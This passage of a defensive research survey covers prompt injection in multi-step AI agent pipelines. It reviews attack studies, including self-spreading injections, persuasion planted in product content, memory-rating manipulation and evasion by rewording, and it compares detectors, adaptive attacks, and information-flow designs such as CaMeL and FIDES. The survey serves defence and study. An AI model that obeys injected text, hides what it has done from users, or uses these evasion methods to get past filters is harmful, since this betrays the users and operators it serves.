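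Rashidi also varied the wording of the injected instruction for GPT-4o mini. A plain request worked in 25% of trials, a claim of authority in 60% and a message assigning the agent a new role in 75%. With 20 trials per wording, none of the differences from the authority wording was statistically significant. Raising the maximum number of turns from three to five or seven made almost no difference.

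He concludes that cleaning only the first tool result would stop 67% of successful injections. This figure depends on the fact that he tested each position equally often, but an attacker who knew that only the first result was cleaned would use the second. In the file-handling tasks, instructions in the second result worked three times out of four.

### Influence that outlasts the instruction

A later step may do what the attacker wants without ever seeing the injected instruction. *Who Is Your Agent Serving?* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026, not the team that counted vulnerable workflows) studied this in proactive agents, which offer suggestions without being asked.

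In the main test, the agent helps a user choose between three options, such as products or travel services. The provider of one option puts instructions in content the agent reads about that option. The instructions tell the agent to favour the option, explain why it suits this particular user and offer help with the next steps. The provider knows nothing about the user, but the agent can draw personal reasons from the user's notes or stored memories.

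GPT-5 acted as the assistant, and six models took turns as the simulated user. In each of three test environments, each of the six models faced 144 cases with the instructions and 144 without. A case counted as a success if the simulated user explicitly chose the provider's option. The instructions raised the average success rate across the six models from 9.5% to 86.9% in one environment, from 15.9% to 62.8% in another and from 27.0% to 60.6% in the third.

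Much of the increase in acceptance came from the personal reasons. In the environment with the largest effect, with GPT-5 as the user, telling the agent only to favour the option raised acceptance from 11.8% to 43.8%. Adding the instruction to give personal reasons raised it to 79.9%, and then adding the offer of help raised it to 88.2%. Adding the offer of help without the personal reasons lowered acceptance from 43.8% to 34.0%.

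The team also ran 25 longer conversations, with GPT-5 on both sides, in which the user could object or suggest alternatives. The instructions raised full approval of the provider's goal from two conversations (8%) to six (24%). These counts are small, so the size of the effect is uncertain.

All the users were simulated, and every option met the user's basic requirements, so the study doesn't show that an agent could sell people something they couldn't use. It matters for pipelines because the user saw only a reasonable proposal, and a scan of that proposal for injected commands would probably have found nothing. An employee who approves drafts in the ticket pipeline would be in much the same position, because the draft might favour the customer's claim without containing any trace of the instruction.

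### A simple model of survival

Suppose an instruction has to pass through k steps, and each step passes it on in working form with probability q. If the steps are independent, the instruction still works after all k steps with probability q^k. With q = 0.8, this is about 41% for four steps and 11% for ten, which makes a long pipeline look fairly safe.

Self-copying instructions can have a much higher q. In the relay of Cohen and colleagues, Gemini 1.5 Flash had a success rate above 90% at the 11th hop, which implies an average q above 0.99. At a constant q of 0.99, about 82% of the copies would have survived to the 20th hop. The actual results were lower, so a constant q fits even this simple chain badly.

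The bigger problem is assuming that steps are independent, because they often share a model, and wording that fools a model once will probably fool it again. If a model always passes on 80 of 100 injected texts and never passes on the other 20, the average q is 0.8, but 80 texts survive four steps instead of the 41 expected under independence. More generally, if Q is the probability that a step passes on a randomly chosen text, the average of Q^k is at least (average of Q)^k. An attacker who tests texts beforehand will send only ones that work. Using different models at different steps helps to the extent that different texts fool them.

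Independence also fails when shared state keeps the original text. In the ticket pipeline, the model that drafts the reply can read the ticket as well as the summary, so it can still find an injected instruction that the summarising model left out. Suppose a longer pipeline has four model steps that all read the original ticket, and each has an independent 20% chance of obeying the instruction. The probability that at least one obeys is 1 − 0.8^4, or 59%. In such a pipeline, each extra step increases the risk.

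Stored text can also take effect later, when an agent retrieves it again. If an assistant passes on an email worm in 20% of replies, and each reply is an independent attempt, the worm has an 89% chance of being passed on at least once in ten replies. Lee and Tiwari showed that an attacker can improve the odds by influencing what an agent remembers. In a simulated town, agents talked in pairs and stored memories, which a model rated for importance from 1 to 10. Without special wording, GPT-4o gave the injected text an average rating of 1.94, and the infection died out after about three turns. When the text included an instruction to give it the top rating, it received a 10 and spread to all 50 agents in about 11 turns.

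In the AutoGen and Crew AI runs, the team found another way to run the code after one of its agents refused. This contradicts the model's further assumption that a failure at one step ends the attack.

### What one step gives the next

Designers can control what passes between steps, but few experiments have varied it. Lee and Tiwari came closest, comparing a system where every agent saw the full message history with one where each agent saw only part of it. The success rate of self-copying attacks was about 20% lower with the partial history, because a single agent that didn't pass on the instruction broke the chain. With the full history, later agents could still read the original instruction. Instructions that didn't copy themselves rarely got past two agents with the partial history.

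This test varied how much each agent saw, but every message was free text. A more useful experiment would compare the same attack when agents pass on the full text, a summary, or a few fixed fields. None of the experiments described here does this, although they give some reasons to expect the results to differ.

Passing on the full text preserves an injected instruction. A summary might remove it, but only if the model actually summarises the text. The summariser in Lee and Tiwari's chain could, once infected, copy the hostile text instead. Even a faithful summary may keep a false claim, like the one about an approved refund in the ticket pipeline.

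Fixed fields restrict the attacker more. If the summarising step can return only "billing", "delivery" or "other", it cannot pass an instruction to the drafting model. The attacker can still try to make the step choose the wrong value, which may be enough if a later step approves refunds automatically. In the main test by Wang and colleagues, the essential outcome was a choice between three options, which would fit in one field.

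The limits also have to cover every field. Triedman and colleagues successfully injected their instruction through an error report, which an engineer might well treat as harmless technical information. If a step returns a strict category plus a free-text status message, an attacker can put the whole attack in the status message.

### What the laboratories leave out

Real permissions can make the harm larger or smaller than these success rates suggest. Rashidi counted an attack as successful when the agent tried to call a tool with the attacker's target. In a real company, the mail server might block the attacker's address, or the database might refuse the change. But one successful call by a worker with access to every customer's record could do far more damage than one by a test agent with a few invented files.

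None of these experiments includes redelivery. Suppose an instruction has a 41% chance of surviving a pipeline, and a crash causes the broker to deliver the message again from the start. If the two runs are independent, the chance that the instruction survives at least once is 65%. The real figure might be lower, because a model often gives similar answers to the same input. A workflow engine that resumed from recorded results wouldn't rerun the completed steps. A test could measure the difference by deliberately stopping workers at different steps.

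The experiments also mostly leave out human review. Cohen and colleagues treated every draft as if the user had sent it, although a careful user might notice a long copied passage and a list of private details. They point out that an attacker could make the copied passage invisible, but the private details would still show.

Finally, some attacks that fail at first succeed after the attacker rewrites the text. Lee and Tiwari tested a defence that put a special symbol in text from other agents so that the model could tell it apart from the user's request. It stopped every attack until they put underscores between the words of the hostile text, after which 76% of attacks succeeded. Adding a label that named the agent behind each message again stopped every attack they tried, but they had written those attacks by hand and note that automated methods might find better ones. Lisichkin's attack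 on Google's Agent Development Kit repository also failed until he rewrote it to look like an ordinary part of the agent's task.

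## Tests of detectors and filters

A detector examines a message, or what a model is about to do after reading it, and flags anything that looks like an injection. A filter blocks or removes whatever the detector flags. A detector's detection rate is the share of hostile messages it flags, and its false-alarm rate is the share of harmless messages it flags. Both rates depend heavily on the test messages and on whether the attackers knew which detector they faced.

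### What each kind of detector examines

The simplest detector is a list of suspicious phrases, such as commands to ignore earlier instructions. It takes little compute and always returns the same result for the same text. But it misses attacks that use new wording, and it flags articles about prompt injection, as Google found when it scanned the public web.

A trained classifier is a small model that has learned from labelled examples of injections and harmless text. It scores each message, and the operator chooses the threshold above which a message counts as hostile. Ordinary email is hard to classify because it is full of instructions. *Mitigating Indirect Prompt Injection via Instruction-Following Intent Analysis* (Kang, Xiang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a professor's email about how to submit homework, which can set off a detector even though an assistant summarising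 the email wouldn't follow its instructions.

*AttriGuard* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of such mistakes indirectly, by counting the harmless tasks an agent still completed. Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 58% of them with no detector and between 33% and 40% with each of three trained classifiers.

A second model can act as a judge that checks whether a message contains instructions aimed at the assistant, and it can take the context into account. This requires an extra model call, and an attacker can try to mislead the judge too, because it has to read the hostile text. One such system, PromptArmor, deletes the instructions it finds. In the same tests, it reduced the average success rate of four standard attacks from 17% to 0.5%, and the agent still completed 54% of the harmless tasks.

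AttriGuard, built by He and colleagues, tests whether outside text caused a tool call, such as when an agent reads an email and then proposes to send money. It makes a weakened copy of everything the agent has read from outside, rewriting structured data as plain sentences and commands as descriptions of what the text contains. It then gives the same model this copy, along with the original task and record of earlier actions, and prompts it for the next step. If the model proposes the same call, AttriGuard allows the original. If the model picks the same tool but fills in different details, another model judges whether the original call fits the user's task. If the model no longer picks that tool, AttriGuard blocks the original call.

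The theory behind this defines the control effect as log p − log p₀, where p is the probability that the model makes the call after reading the original text and p₀ is the probability after reading a version that cannot steer it. If p is 0.9 and p₀ is 0.8, the effect is about 0.1 in natural logarithms, and the user's task probably justified the call. If p₀ is only 0.01, the effect is 4.5, and the outside text probably caused the call. These probabilities are generally unavailable for commercial models, so AttriGuard runs the comparison once and checks whether the model still makes the call after reading the version that cannot steer it.

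None of the four standard attacks succeeded against AttriGuard in 882 test cases. With AttriGuard, the agent completed 67% of harmless tasks on Gemini, more than with no defence, and 54% on Llama 3.3, down from 60%. Because task completion can rise when a defence is added, it is an imprecise substitute for a false-alarm rate.

AttriGuard would do little to protect the support-ticket pipeline, because its two model steps return text and never call a tool. He et al. excluded attacks that only change what a model writes, as well as tasks that let outside content determine the action, such as completing a to-do list in a file that an attacker can edit. A developer sets a similar task by telling a model to help whoever sent an email.

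The remaining kind of detector reads a model's activations, the numbers that its layers produce while it processes text. In *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained simple classifiers, called probes, on the activations of eight open-weight models. Each probe uses a weighted sum of the activations to estimate whether the latest tool result contained an injection. The strictest test used attacks, tasks and system prompts all absent from the training data.

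The best probe for each model had an AUROC between 0.934 and 0.979, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. An AUROC of 0.95 means the probe ranks a randomly chosen injected example above a randomly chosen clean one 95% of the time. An operator can't work out from this how many false alarms to expect at a given threshold.

Models often obeyed an injection even when their activations showed clear signs of it. The team therefore used the probe to trigger a short warning at the start of the model's reasoning. On Qwen3.5-27B, this cut the attack success rate from 34.6% to 0%, while the share of harmless tasks completed fell from 92.4% to 89.7%. A company that rents a model through an API usually can't read its activations. But when a small open model read records of other models' runs, a probe on it did about as well as those models' own probes, so a company could run a small model with a probe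 alongside the rented one.

### An email challenge with known defences

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay et al., 2025) tested a classifier, a judge and an activation probe against people trying to beat them. The organisers, mostly from Microsoft, built a simulated email assistant, and participants sent it emails. To succeed, an email had to reach the model, get past the defence and make the assistant send a particular message to a particular address. At the hardest level, the message also had to contain a profit forecast from someone else's email.

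Participants knew how each defence worked, got feedback on every attempt and faced no penalty for failing. They could not see the assistant's system prompt or its replies. The first phase ran from December 2024 to February 2025, and a second phase with stronger defences followed that spring. In total, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions. In the first phase, roughly 3,000 of about 371,000 submissions (0.8%) met every condition.

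About 4% of the emails that got past a detector made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 19% of the detected ones. Part of this gap may come from participants who sent harmless text to see how a defence reacted. But the gap also suggests that disguising an instruction often makes the model less likely to follow it.

The team later reran the detectors on every submission that had triggered the email tool. They measured false alarms separately on 1,000 ordinary emails from the Enron archive. They tried TaskTracker, the activation probe, on several models.

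| Detector | Detected, first phase (25,323 attacks) | Detected, second phase (3,688 attacks) | False alarms on Enron emails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier, two versions | 60% and 68% | 43% and 49% | 0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-3 | 76% | 90% | 4.0% |
| TaskTracker on Phi-4 | 88% | 99.8% | 5.7% |
| Second model as judge | 99.4% | 96.5% | 5.0% |
| Classifier, both probes and judge, flagging if any one does | 99.8% | Not reported | 10.0% |

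The detection figures for the classifier and TaskTracker come from a stricter threshold than the false-alarm figures. At the looser threshold, detection would be the same or higher. Microsoft researchers reported that the classifier, a Microsoft product, was the weakest detector in the test, which makes that finding more credible.

Persistent attackers often beat the judge despite its 99.4% figure. At the hardest level, with GPT-4o mini as the assistant, 32% of the teams that tried eventually got past the judge, compared with 60% for the classifier, 44% for TaskTracker and 17% for all the defences combined. Across all levels, the teams that beat the judge had made an average of 506 submissions before their first success, compared with 89 for the classifier. An attacker using a script could send 506 submissions in an afternoon.

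In the second phase, nobody beat the full set of defences on GPT-4o mini. The organisers had added a blocklist, a more sophisticated pattern list that matched first-phase attacks and their paraphrases. They had also updated the classifier, the probes, the judge's instructions and the assistant's prompt, so Abdelnabi and colleagues can't say how much the blocklist contributed.

### Scores against adaptive attackers

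Researchers often test a defence on a fixed set of attacks, many of which follow well-known templates. An adaptive attacker studies the defence and changes the attack until it works. In October 2025, Milad Nasr and colleagues published *The Attacker Moves Second*, which examines how existing defences perform against such attackers. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, cite it as showing that adaptive attacks easily bypass defences that had reported attack success rates of 0%.

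He and colleagues adapted Nasr's method to compare AttriGuard with other defences. They gave an automated search up to 200 attempts at each of 61 cases, along with a description of the defence and feedback on what it had blocked.

| Defence | Fixed attacks, Gemini 2.5 | Adaptive attacks, Gemini 2.5 | Adaptive attacks, Llama 3.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIGuard, a trained classifier | 5% | 52% | 56% |
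| PromptArmor, a second model | 0% | 30% | 41% |
| MELON, which compares the run with a masked rerun | 0% | 82% | Not tested |
| AttriGuard | 0% | 7% | 10% |

The percentages are attack success rates. PromptArmor, MELON and AttriGuard look identical in the test with fixed attacks, so that test doesn't help choose between them. Like AttriGuard, MELON compares two runs, so the comparison alone can't explain AttriGuard's better result.

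AttriGuard's figures represent four and six successful attacks out of 61, and its own designers ran the test. An independent team with an incentive to break it might succeed more often, but giving the search 500 attempts on Gemini produced no further successes against AttriGuard. Every successful attack aimed to make the agent visit a website. Many tasks normally involve looking up a page, so the attacker could present the address as useful information without giving a command.

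Kang and colleagues tested IntentGuard, which has the model list the instructions it intends to follow and then checks whether any came from untrusted text. In one web-browsing test, it reduced the success rate of an adaptive attack from 100% to 8.5%, and the team reports no false positives. Dong and colleagues also rewrote attacks until they succeeded against the agent, and their probes still detected almost all of them. But they didn't optimise the attacks to fool the probes, so the result is weaker evidence of how well the probes would detect attacks from someone who knows about them.

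Models trained to resist injection can seem more resistant than they are for the same reason. Abdelnabi and colleagues replayed emails from their challenge against Meta SecAlign and GPT-5, though the emails had not been written to target either model. The emails succeeded 32% of the time against SecAlign, compared with below 5% on earlier benchmarks, and 23% of the time against GPT-5, compared with at most 0.2% on earlier agent benchmarks.

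### How often models obey with no detector

An attack that gets past a detector still has to work on the model. The security company Gray Swan measured how often attacks work on models in a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. Several AI companies supported the competition, as did government institutes in Britain and the United States. The 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models in 41 scenarios, which covered office tools, coding and control of a computer screen. About 3% of the attempts (8,648) succeeded, with rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

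Participants could see the whole conversation and the exact action they had to cause, which a real attacker usually can't. Dziemian and colleagues therefore call the rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks. But in most scenarios, an attack succeeded only if the model also concealed it from the user in its final answer. This condition matters less in an unattended pipeline, where there may be nobody to read that answer. Without that condition, Gemini 2.5 Pro would fail in about 16% of attempts, and the most resistant models in 1% to 3%.

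Successes rose roughly in line with attempts, so participants didn't run out of attacks that worked. Attacks that had succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 also worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time. An attacker who doesn't know which model a company uses could therefore practise on the most resistant one.

These were 2025 models, and newer ones may do better. Gray Swan has repeated the competition with later models, and *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) lists rounds up to August 2026.

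### Hostile content in very large files

Most detector tests use short messages, but a customer can attach a large file to a ticket. Cloudflare (2026) studied an automated pipeline that checks Workers, the small programs customers run on its network, for abuse. In March 2026 the company's researchers had found a script padded with thousands of lines of comments assuring AI reviewers that the code was harmless.

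The researchers took 100 scripts already confirmed as malicious or abusive, inserted between 1 and 1,000 reassuring comments, and asked seven models for a verdict, making 18,400 calls in all. The models flagged at least 94% of scripts under 500 KB with no added comments. For files over 3 MB, detection fell to 18% with no added comments and 12% with 20 comments. Much of the code in these larger files came from harmless software libraries.

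This is partly because the models never read the whole file. None of them could take in more than 2.8 MB, so the researchers had to shorten 47 of the scripts. Cloudflare says the models also missed malicious code that they did receive, because so much harmless code surrounded it.

Cloudflare also reports that comments reduced detection most when they made up less than 1% of a file, with average detection falling from 67% to 53%. File size probably explains most of this, since the same few comments make up a smaller share of a larger file. When Cloudflare compared files of similar size, adding 20 comments made little difference overall, though detection by one of the cheaper models fell from 90% to 67%.

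With 1,000 comments, some models stopped giving a usable verdict and returned garbled text or refusals. A worker that blocks a file only when the answer is "malicious" would let these files through. Holding any file without a clear verdict is safer.

Splitting a large file into pieces would ensure that the detector reads all of it, but each piece adds a chance of a false alarm. With a 1% false-alarm rate per piece and 50 independent pieces, a harmless file has a 39% chance of being flagged at least once. Cloudflare tested only malicious scripts, so its study did not measure a false-alarm rate.

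### Flags in a busy queue

Suppose 1,000,000 messages pass through a queue and 100 of them are hostile. A detector with a 95% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate would produce these results:

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| 100 hostile messages | 95 | 5 |
| 999,900 harmless messages | 9,999 | 989,901 |

Fewer than 1% of the 10,094 flagged messages are hostile. Reviewing them at 30 seconds each would take a person 84 hours, and the reviewer might well stop reading carefully after a hundred false alarms in a row. If the worker drops flagged messages instead, about 10,000 customers get no reply.

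At the 5% false-alarm rate it had on Enron emails, the judge would produce about 50,000 false alarms in this queue. The full combination, at 10%, would produce about 100,000. For half the flags to be genuine, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.01%, or about one in 10,500 harmless messages. A test on 1,000 emails can't establish a rate that low. Even the classifier, which raised no false alarms on the Enron sample, could have an actual false-alarm rate of up to about 0.3% (at 95% confidence), or 3,000 per million messages.

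Combining detectors raises or lowers both the detection rate and the false alarm rate, depending on the rule. If a flag from any one detector is enough, the pipeline catches more attacks but raises more false alarms. If two detectors must both flag a message, each has the rates in the example, and their errors are independent, the pipeline flags about 90 hostile and 100 harmless messages. That is a manageable number to review, but the pipeline misses about 10 attacks instead of 5. The errors are unlikely to be independent, however, because an email full of legitimate instructions can confuse both detectors.

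### Repeated tries and redelivery

If each try succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in n tries is 1 − (1 − p)^n. With p = 2%, this is about 10% after 5 tries and 64% after 50.

Real attack attempts are rarely independent. Attackers learn from failures, which raises their chances, while a model that rejects one wording will probably reject it again. Averages can also hide cases where no attack works. In 24 of the 37 scenarios counted in the Gray Swan competition results, no attack on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded, so its average attack success rate of 0.5% doesn't mean that attacks would eventually succeed in every scenario.

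Redelivery can give an attacker another try with no extra effort. This doesn't help against a pattern list or an ordinary classifier, which should give the same verdict on the same text, but a judge model or an agent may answer differently. He et al. saw results vary between runs even with randomness set to its minimum, and when Dziemian et al. reran successful attacks on the same model, some failed.

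The danger is greatest when a worker rejects a hostile ticket by raising an error, because SQS then delivers it again. If the judge misses a hostile ticket 5% of the time, independently on each delivery, and the queue allows five deliveries, the ticket has a 23% chance of getting through at least once. A slow detector can also cause redelivery. In one test, AttriGuard raised the average time for a task from 11 to 32 seconds, longer than the default visibility timeout.

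The worker can prevent this by saving the first verdict in a database under the ticket number, a fingerprint of the exact text and the detector's version. On any later delivery, it looks for a saved verdict before calling the detector. If two workers check the ticket at the same time, the database should accept only the first verdict, and both workers should use it. The worker must save the verdict before any later step runs, since a crash before the save would lead to a fresh check.

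If the detector wrongly allows a hostile ticket, each redelivery gives the ticket another chance to influence the summarising model unless the worker stores that model's output as well as the verdict. A workflow engine that records completed steps stores both, provided the check is one of those steps. Storing them does not stop an attacker who changes a word and sends a new ticket. To stop that, the company would have to limit how many flagged tickets it accepts from each sender, which requires the queue message or the ticket to identify the sender.

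### One layer or false confidence

The email challenge provides the best evidence for filters. Combining defences reduced the share of successful teams from 60% with the classifier alone to 17%, and disguising an attack seemed to make it less effective. If a detector misses 5% of attacks and the model behind it obeys 5% of those it receives, only 0.25% of all attacks succeed. Most attackers are also less skilled than the prize-winners in these contests, and a simple filter would stop many of the crude injections that Google found on public web pages. Even a detector that blocks nothing can help, because staff can see from a burst of flags that somebody is attempting an attack.

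Critics who think filters give false confidence can cite the same numbers. At 0.25% per try, an attacker with 1,000 independent tries has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once, and an unattended queue may well accept 1,000 messages. A company that sees a 0% attack rate in a vendor's test may give its worker permissions it would otherwise have withheld, so a rare miss does more harm. Detectors also have no hostile text to find in workflow identity hijacking, where a stranger simply asks for the data.

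The two arguments conflict only if a company uses a filter to justify granting access. Dziemian and colleagues want designs that restrict what agents can do and keep untrusted text from controlling their actions, in addition to better-trained models. Abdelnabi and colleagues are more hopeful about detection, but want detectors to check whom an instruction addresses and whether the user asked for the action. For the ticket pipeline, a filter is worth having if the company can review the tickets it flags. But the company should set the worker's permissions on the assumption that some hostile tickets will get through, because every detector tested here missed some attacks.

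## Designs that limit untrusted text by construction

Some designs assume that a model will sometimes obey hostile text, and they limit what that text can cause. Ordinary program code enforces the limits, so an attacker can't get past them just by rewording the text. The most general method is information-flow control, which dates from the 1970s. Each piece of data carries labels, and anything a program makes from that data inherits them. Before a privileged action, the program checks the labels against a policy.

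### How labels combine

In the simplest version, a trust label is 1 for trusted data and 0 for untrusted data. An output is no more trusted than its least trusted input:

trust(output) = min(trust(input 1), …, trust(input n))

An action takes its trust from the decision to perform it and from its arguments, such as a recipient and a message. The program goes ahead only if the result reaches the minimum for that kind of action:

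min(trust(decision), trust(argument 1), …, trust(argument n)) ≥ required trust

A model step's inputs include everything in its prompt. Nobody can reliably tell which sentences shaped the model's answer, so one untrusted sentence in the prompt makes the whole answer untrusted.

*Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (Costa, Köpf and colleagues, 2025) adds a second label that lists who may read the data. If A, B and C may read one document and B, C and D may read another, only B and C may read a summary of both, so a program may send the summary only to them. Labels of each kind form a lattice, an ordering in which any two labels have a least upper bound. An output's label is the least upper bound of its inputs' labels.

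### The reply that the rule blocks

Suppose the intake program in the support-ticket pipeline has verified the sender's address, so the address counts as trusted. The labels then develop like this:

| Stage | Trust of the new data | Who may read it |
|---|---|---|
| Queue message | Trusted, because the intake program wrote it | Staff |
| 1. Read the ticket | Untrusted, except for the verified address | The customer and staff |
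| 2. Look up the customer | Trusted for orders; untrusted for earlier tickets and notes that quote the customer | The customer and staff for orders; only staff for staff notes |
| 3. Summarise the account | Untrusted | Only staff |
| 4. Draft the reply | Untrusted | Only staff |
| 5. Send the reply | Blocked | Blocked |

If every argument used to send mail must be trusted, the draft fails the trust check. It also fails the reader check, because the model's input included staff notes that the customer isn't allowed to read. A draft reply to an honest customer fails both checks for the same reasons, so the company has to change something before the pipeline can answer anyone.

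Keeping staff notes out of both prompts lets the reply pass the reader check. For the trust check, Costa and colleagues suggest a finer-grained policy that requires the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted, but not the message. The decision to send is trusted here because the company's own code always runs step 5, whatever the ticket contains. The reply now goes out, and although a hostile ticket can still make it rude or false, it can't change who receives it.

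This outcome depends on verifying the address, because in the scheme of Costa and colleagues a tool's output also inherits the labels of the tool's arguments. If the job looks up a customer using an address that anyone could have typed, the whole record becomes untrusted, including the stored email address, and step 5 blocks the reply again.

Another option is to limit the model to a fixed set of outputs. If the summarising model can return only one of three categories, ordinary code can pick the matching standard reply and fill in the order details. The ticket's author can then influence the result by at most log₂ 3 bits, or about 1.6 bits. Costa and colleagues include the output's type in its label, so a policy can accept an untrusted yes-or-no answer where it would reject untrusted prose.

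Counting bits measures how much an attacker can say, but not how much damage a wrong choice does. A pipeline that repeatedly asked a model to choose one letter of the alphabet could also reassemble a complete hostile instruction from the answers.

### Labels in queues, databases and checkpoints

*Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes labels as following data throughout its lifetime within a computing system. A ticket pipeline crosses several systems, and a label in one worker's memory disappears when that worker finishes. The pipeline therefore has to store the label in the message's attributes, in a database column beside each text field, and in each checkpoint with the recorded result. A developer who saves the summary as a plain string loses the label without an error.

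Losing the label matters most in step 5, because later jobs read the reply and the CRM line stored there. Without a label, they may trust that text because of the account that wrote it, as the dispatcher in Google's ADK repository did. A safer rule is to treat any unlabeled text as untrusted and readable only by staff. A dropped label then blocks the reply, which someone will probably notice, instead of causing a silent leak.

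The surrounding code should work out the trust label from the inputs and store it where the model's output can't overwrite it. The model must not write the label, because if it returns a summary and a trust field in one object, an attacker can inject an instruction to set that field to "trusted".

Retries also complicate human approval. Suppose an employee reads a draft and raises its label to trusted, a step called endorsement. If the broker then redelivers the message, the model writes a new draft that nobody has read. The approval therefore has to be tied to the exact text rather than the ticket. A workflow engine that replays its history avoids this problem if it restores the recorded draft and its label together.

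There is little evidence on how well labels survive in practice. Costa and colleagues label stored data in their formal model, but in their experiments they attached labels as each tool read its data. According to Chu, no benchmark in the survey tests attacks that carry over from one session to another.

### Six patterns for narrow agents

*Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) argues that general-purpose agents are unlikely to offer reliable safety guarantees while they depend on current language models. It recommends narrower agents, built so that untrusted text can't trigger any harmful action once the agent has read it. The paper's six patterns achieve this to different degrees.

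| Pattern | How it works | What hostile text can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model turns a request into one of a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the wrong action from the list, if the request itself is hostile |
| Plan then execute | The model fixes the list of actions before it reads outside data | Change the details of those actions, such as an email's wording |
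| Map-reduce | A separate model without tools reads each document and returns a restricted answer, which code or another model combines with the rest | Get its own document misclassified |
| Dual LLM | One model plans and uses tools but sees only placeholders for outside text; another reads the text and has no tools | Change the text behind a placeholder |
| Code then execute | The model writes a program, which then runs on the outside data | Change the data, but not the program |
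| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's request after turning it into a query | Influence the query, but not how the model presents the results |

The ticket pipeline already follows plan-then-execute, because its developer fixed the five steps in advance. In an example from Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, a hidden instruction in an incoming email can't add a step to an email assistant's plan, but it could still make the assistant search for extra information and encode it in the reply with non-printing characters. Restricting the search to one customer's record, as the ticket pipeline does, limits what such a reply could reveal.

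The paper applies the patterns to ten cases, including a customer-service chatbot and a tool for screening job applications. It evaluates each design by reasoning about possible attacks and doesn't report success rates.

### CaMeL

In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues implemented code-then-execute in a working system called CaMeL. It builds on the dual LLM pattern that Simon Willison, the developer who named prompt injection, proposed in 2023. In *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks*, Willison (2025) welcomed the system after two and a half years in which he had seen "alarmingly little progress".

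A privileged model reads the user's request and writes a short program in a restricted form of Python. The model never sees the emails or documents the program will handle. To extract information from them, the program calls a quarantined model, which has no tools. According to TechSpot, a secure interpreter runs the program and tracks where every value came from. If untrusted content has influenced a value that a sensitive action would use, the interpreter can block the action or ask the user to confirm it.

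Outside text therefore can't add a line to the program, even if it completely controls the quarantined model, provided that the request is trustworthy and the interpreter and policies are correct. CaMeL doesn't guarantee that the values the program handles are true. If the program formats today's calendar and emails it to the user's boss, a hostile calendar entry can still change what the boss reads.

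A ticket pipeline has no trusted user making requests, but the developer's standing instruction can take the place of a request. The company could review one program and use it for every ticket. When an action needs confirmation, the worker would have to hold the ticket for an employee because there is no user to ask.

*Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that Python's exceptions, changeable types and ability to inspect itself make it hard to analyse a program's data flows in advance. It also explains that CaMeL can refuse a particular email because of where its contents came from, whereas a sandbox that permits outgoing mail permits all of it.

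*AGENTSYS* (Wen, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks in simulated banking, travel, office and Slack settings. No attack succeeded, but GPT-4o mini with CaMeL completed only 30% of the tasks when not under attack, down from 64% without a defence. This may overstate the drop for a stronger model, because Wen and colleagues designed a competing system and a small model is likely to struggle to write a correct program before it has seen any data.

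### FIDES

Costa and colleagues at Microsoft built FIDES to give the planning model more freedom. The planner starts with a trusted request. When a tool returns something less trusted than what the planner has read so far, FIDES stores it in a variable and shows the planner only the variable's name. The planner can pass the variable to another tool or have a quarantined model answer a question about it. It can also open the variable, but then its context becomes untrusted and the policy blocks most consequential actions.

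For example, a user might ask an agent to read three emails and create a calendar event if one of them requests a meeting. A quarantined model returns yes or no, and the planner reads only that answer. If the answer is yes, a second call extracts the date and participants into a variable, which the planner passes to the calendar tool without reading it. A hostile email could put a false meeting in the calendar, but it couldn't make the planner send mail.

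Costa and colleagues prove that this kind of label tracking can enforce explicit secrecy, which means that the tool calls in a run can't copy a secret to a place the attacker can see. Formally, let g be the combined effect of those calls on the stored data. If two states of the data, d₁ and d₂, differ only in secrets and so look identical to the attacker, then g(d₁) and g(d₂) must also look identical to the attacker.

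The proof treats the model as deterministic and assumes that the labels are correct. It doesn't cover what an attacker can learn from the choice, order or timing of the agent's tool calls. If the ticket pipeline answered customers in good standing immediately and held other tickets for review, the delay alone would reveal that an account was not in good standing.

With GPT-4o, the researchers counted 152 successful attacks against an ordinary agent, 21 against FIDES with its policy checks off and none with the checks on. They did not count attacks that altered text without leaking data or changing what the agent did. They labelled a field untrusted whenever one of the benchmark's attacks used it, so every attack arrived in a correctly labelled field. This tests enforcement fairly, but a company wouldn't know in advance which fields attackers would use.

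In one run, the agent was asked to change a user's password if a recent transaction looked suspicious. FIDES hid the transaction's untrusted description, but the agent saw a high amount, which was labeled trusted, and changed the password. That label was misleading because whoever sends money to an account chooses the amount, so an outsider could influence that field too.

The tested version of FIDES also left out fixed-choice outputs, the most useful feature for the ticket pipeline, because most AgentDojo tasks didn't need them.

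### AgentSys

AgentSys, built by Wen and colleagues, limits what one model can pass to another. Before the main agent calls a tool, it declares which fields the result should contain, such as a list of names and email addresses. A temporary worker agent reads the tool's raw output and fills in those fields. The system then discards the worker and everything else it read. This prevents a hostile instruction from staying in the main agent's context, where the model would reread it at every later decision.

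The worker can call further tools. If a call could have outside effects, another model first checks whether it fits the user's request, without seeing any raw tool output. If the checker rejects the call, a third model strips the text of anything that resembles an instruction and the worker tries again, up to a fixed limit.

AgentSys gives no formal guarantee. The declared fields guide the worker's answer, but the program that receives it checks only that it is valid JSON, so the answer may not match those fields. A text field can still contain an instruction, and the checker doesn't examine the main agent's own tool calls.

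It nevertheless performed well, mainly because it separated the agents. With separation but neither the checker nor the text cleaner, 2.2% of attacks succeeded, compared with 8.6% with the checker and cleaner but no separation.

| Design and model | Tasks completed without attacks | Successful attacks |
|---|---|---|
| No defence, GPT-4o mini | 64% | 31% |
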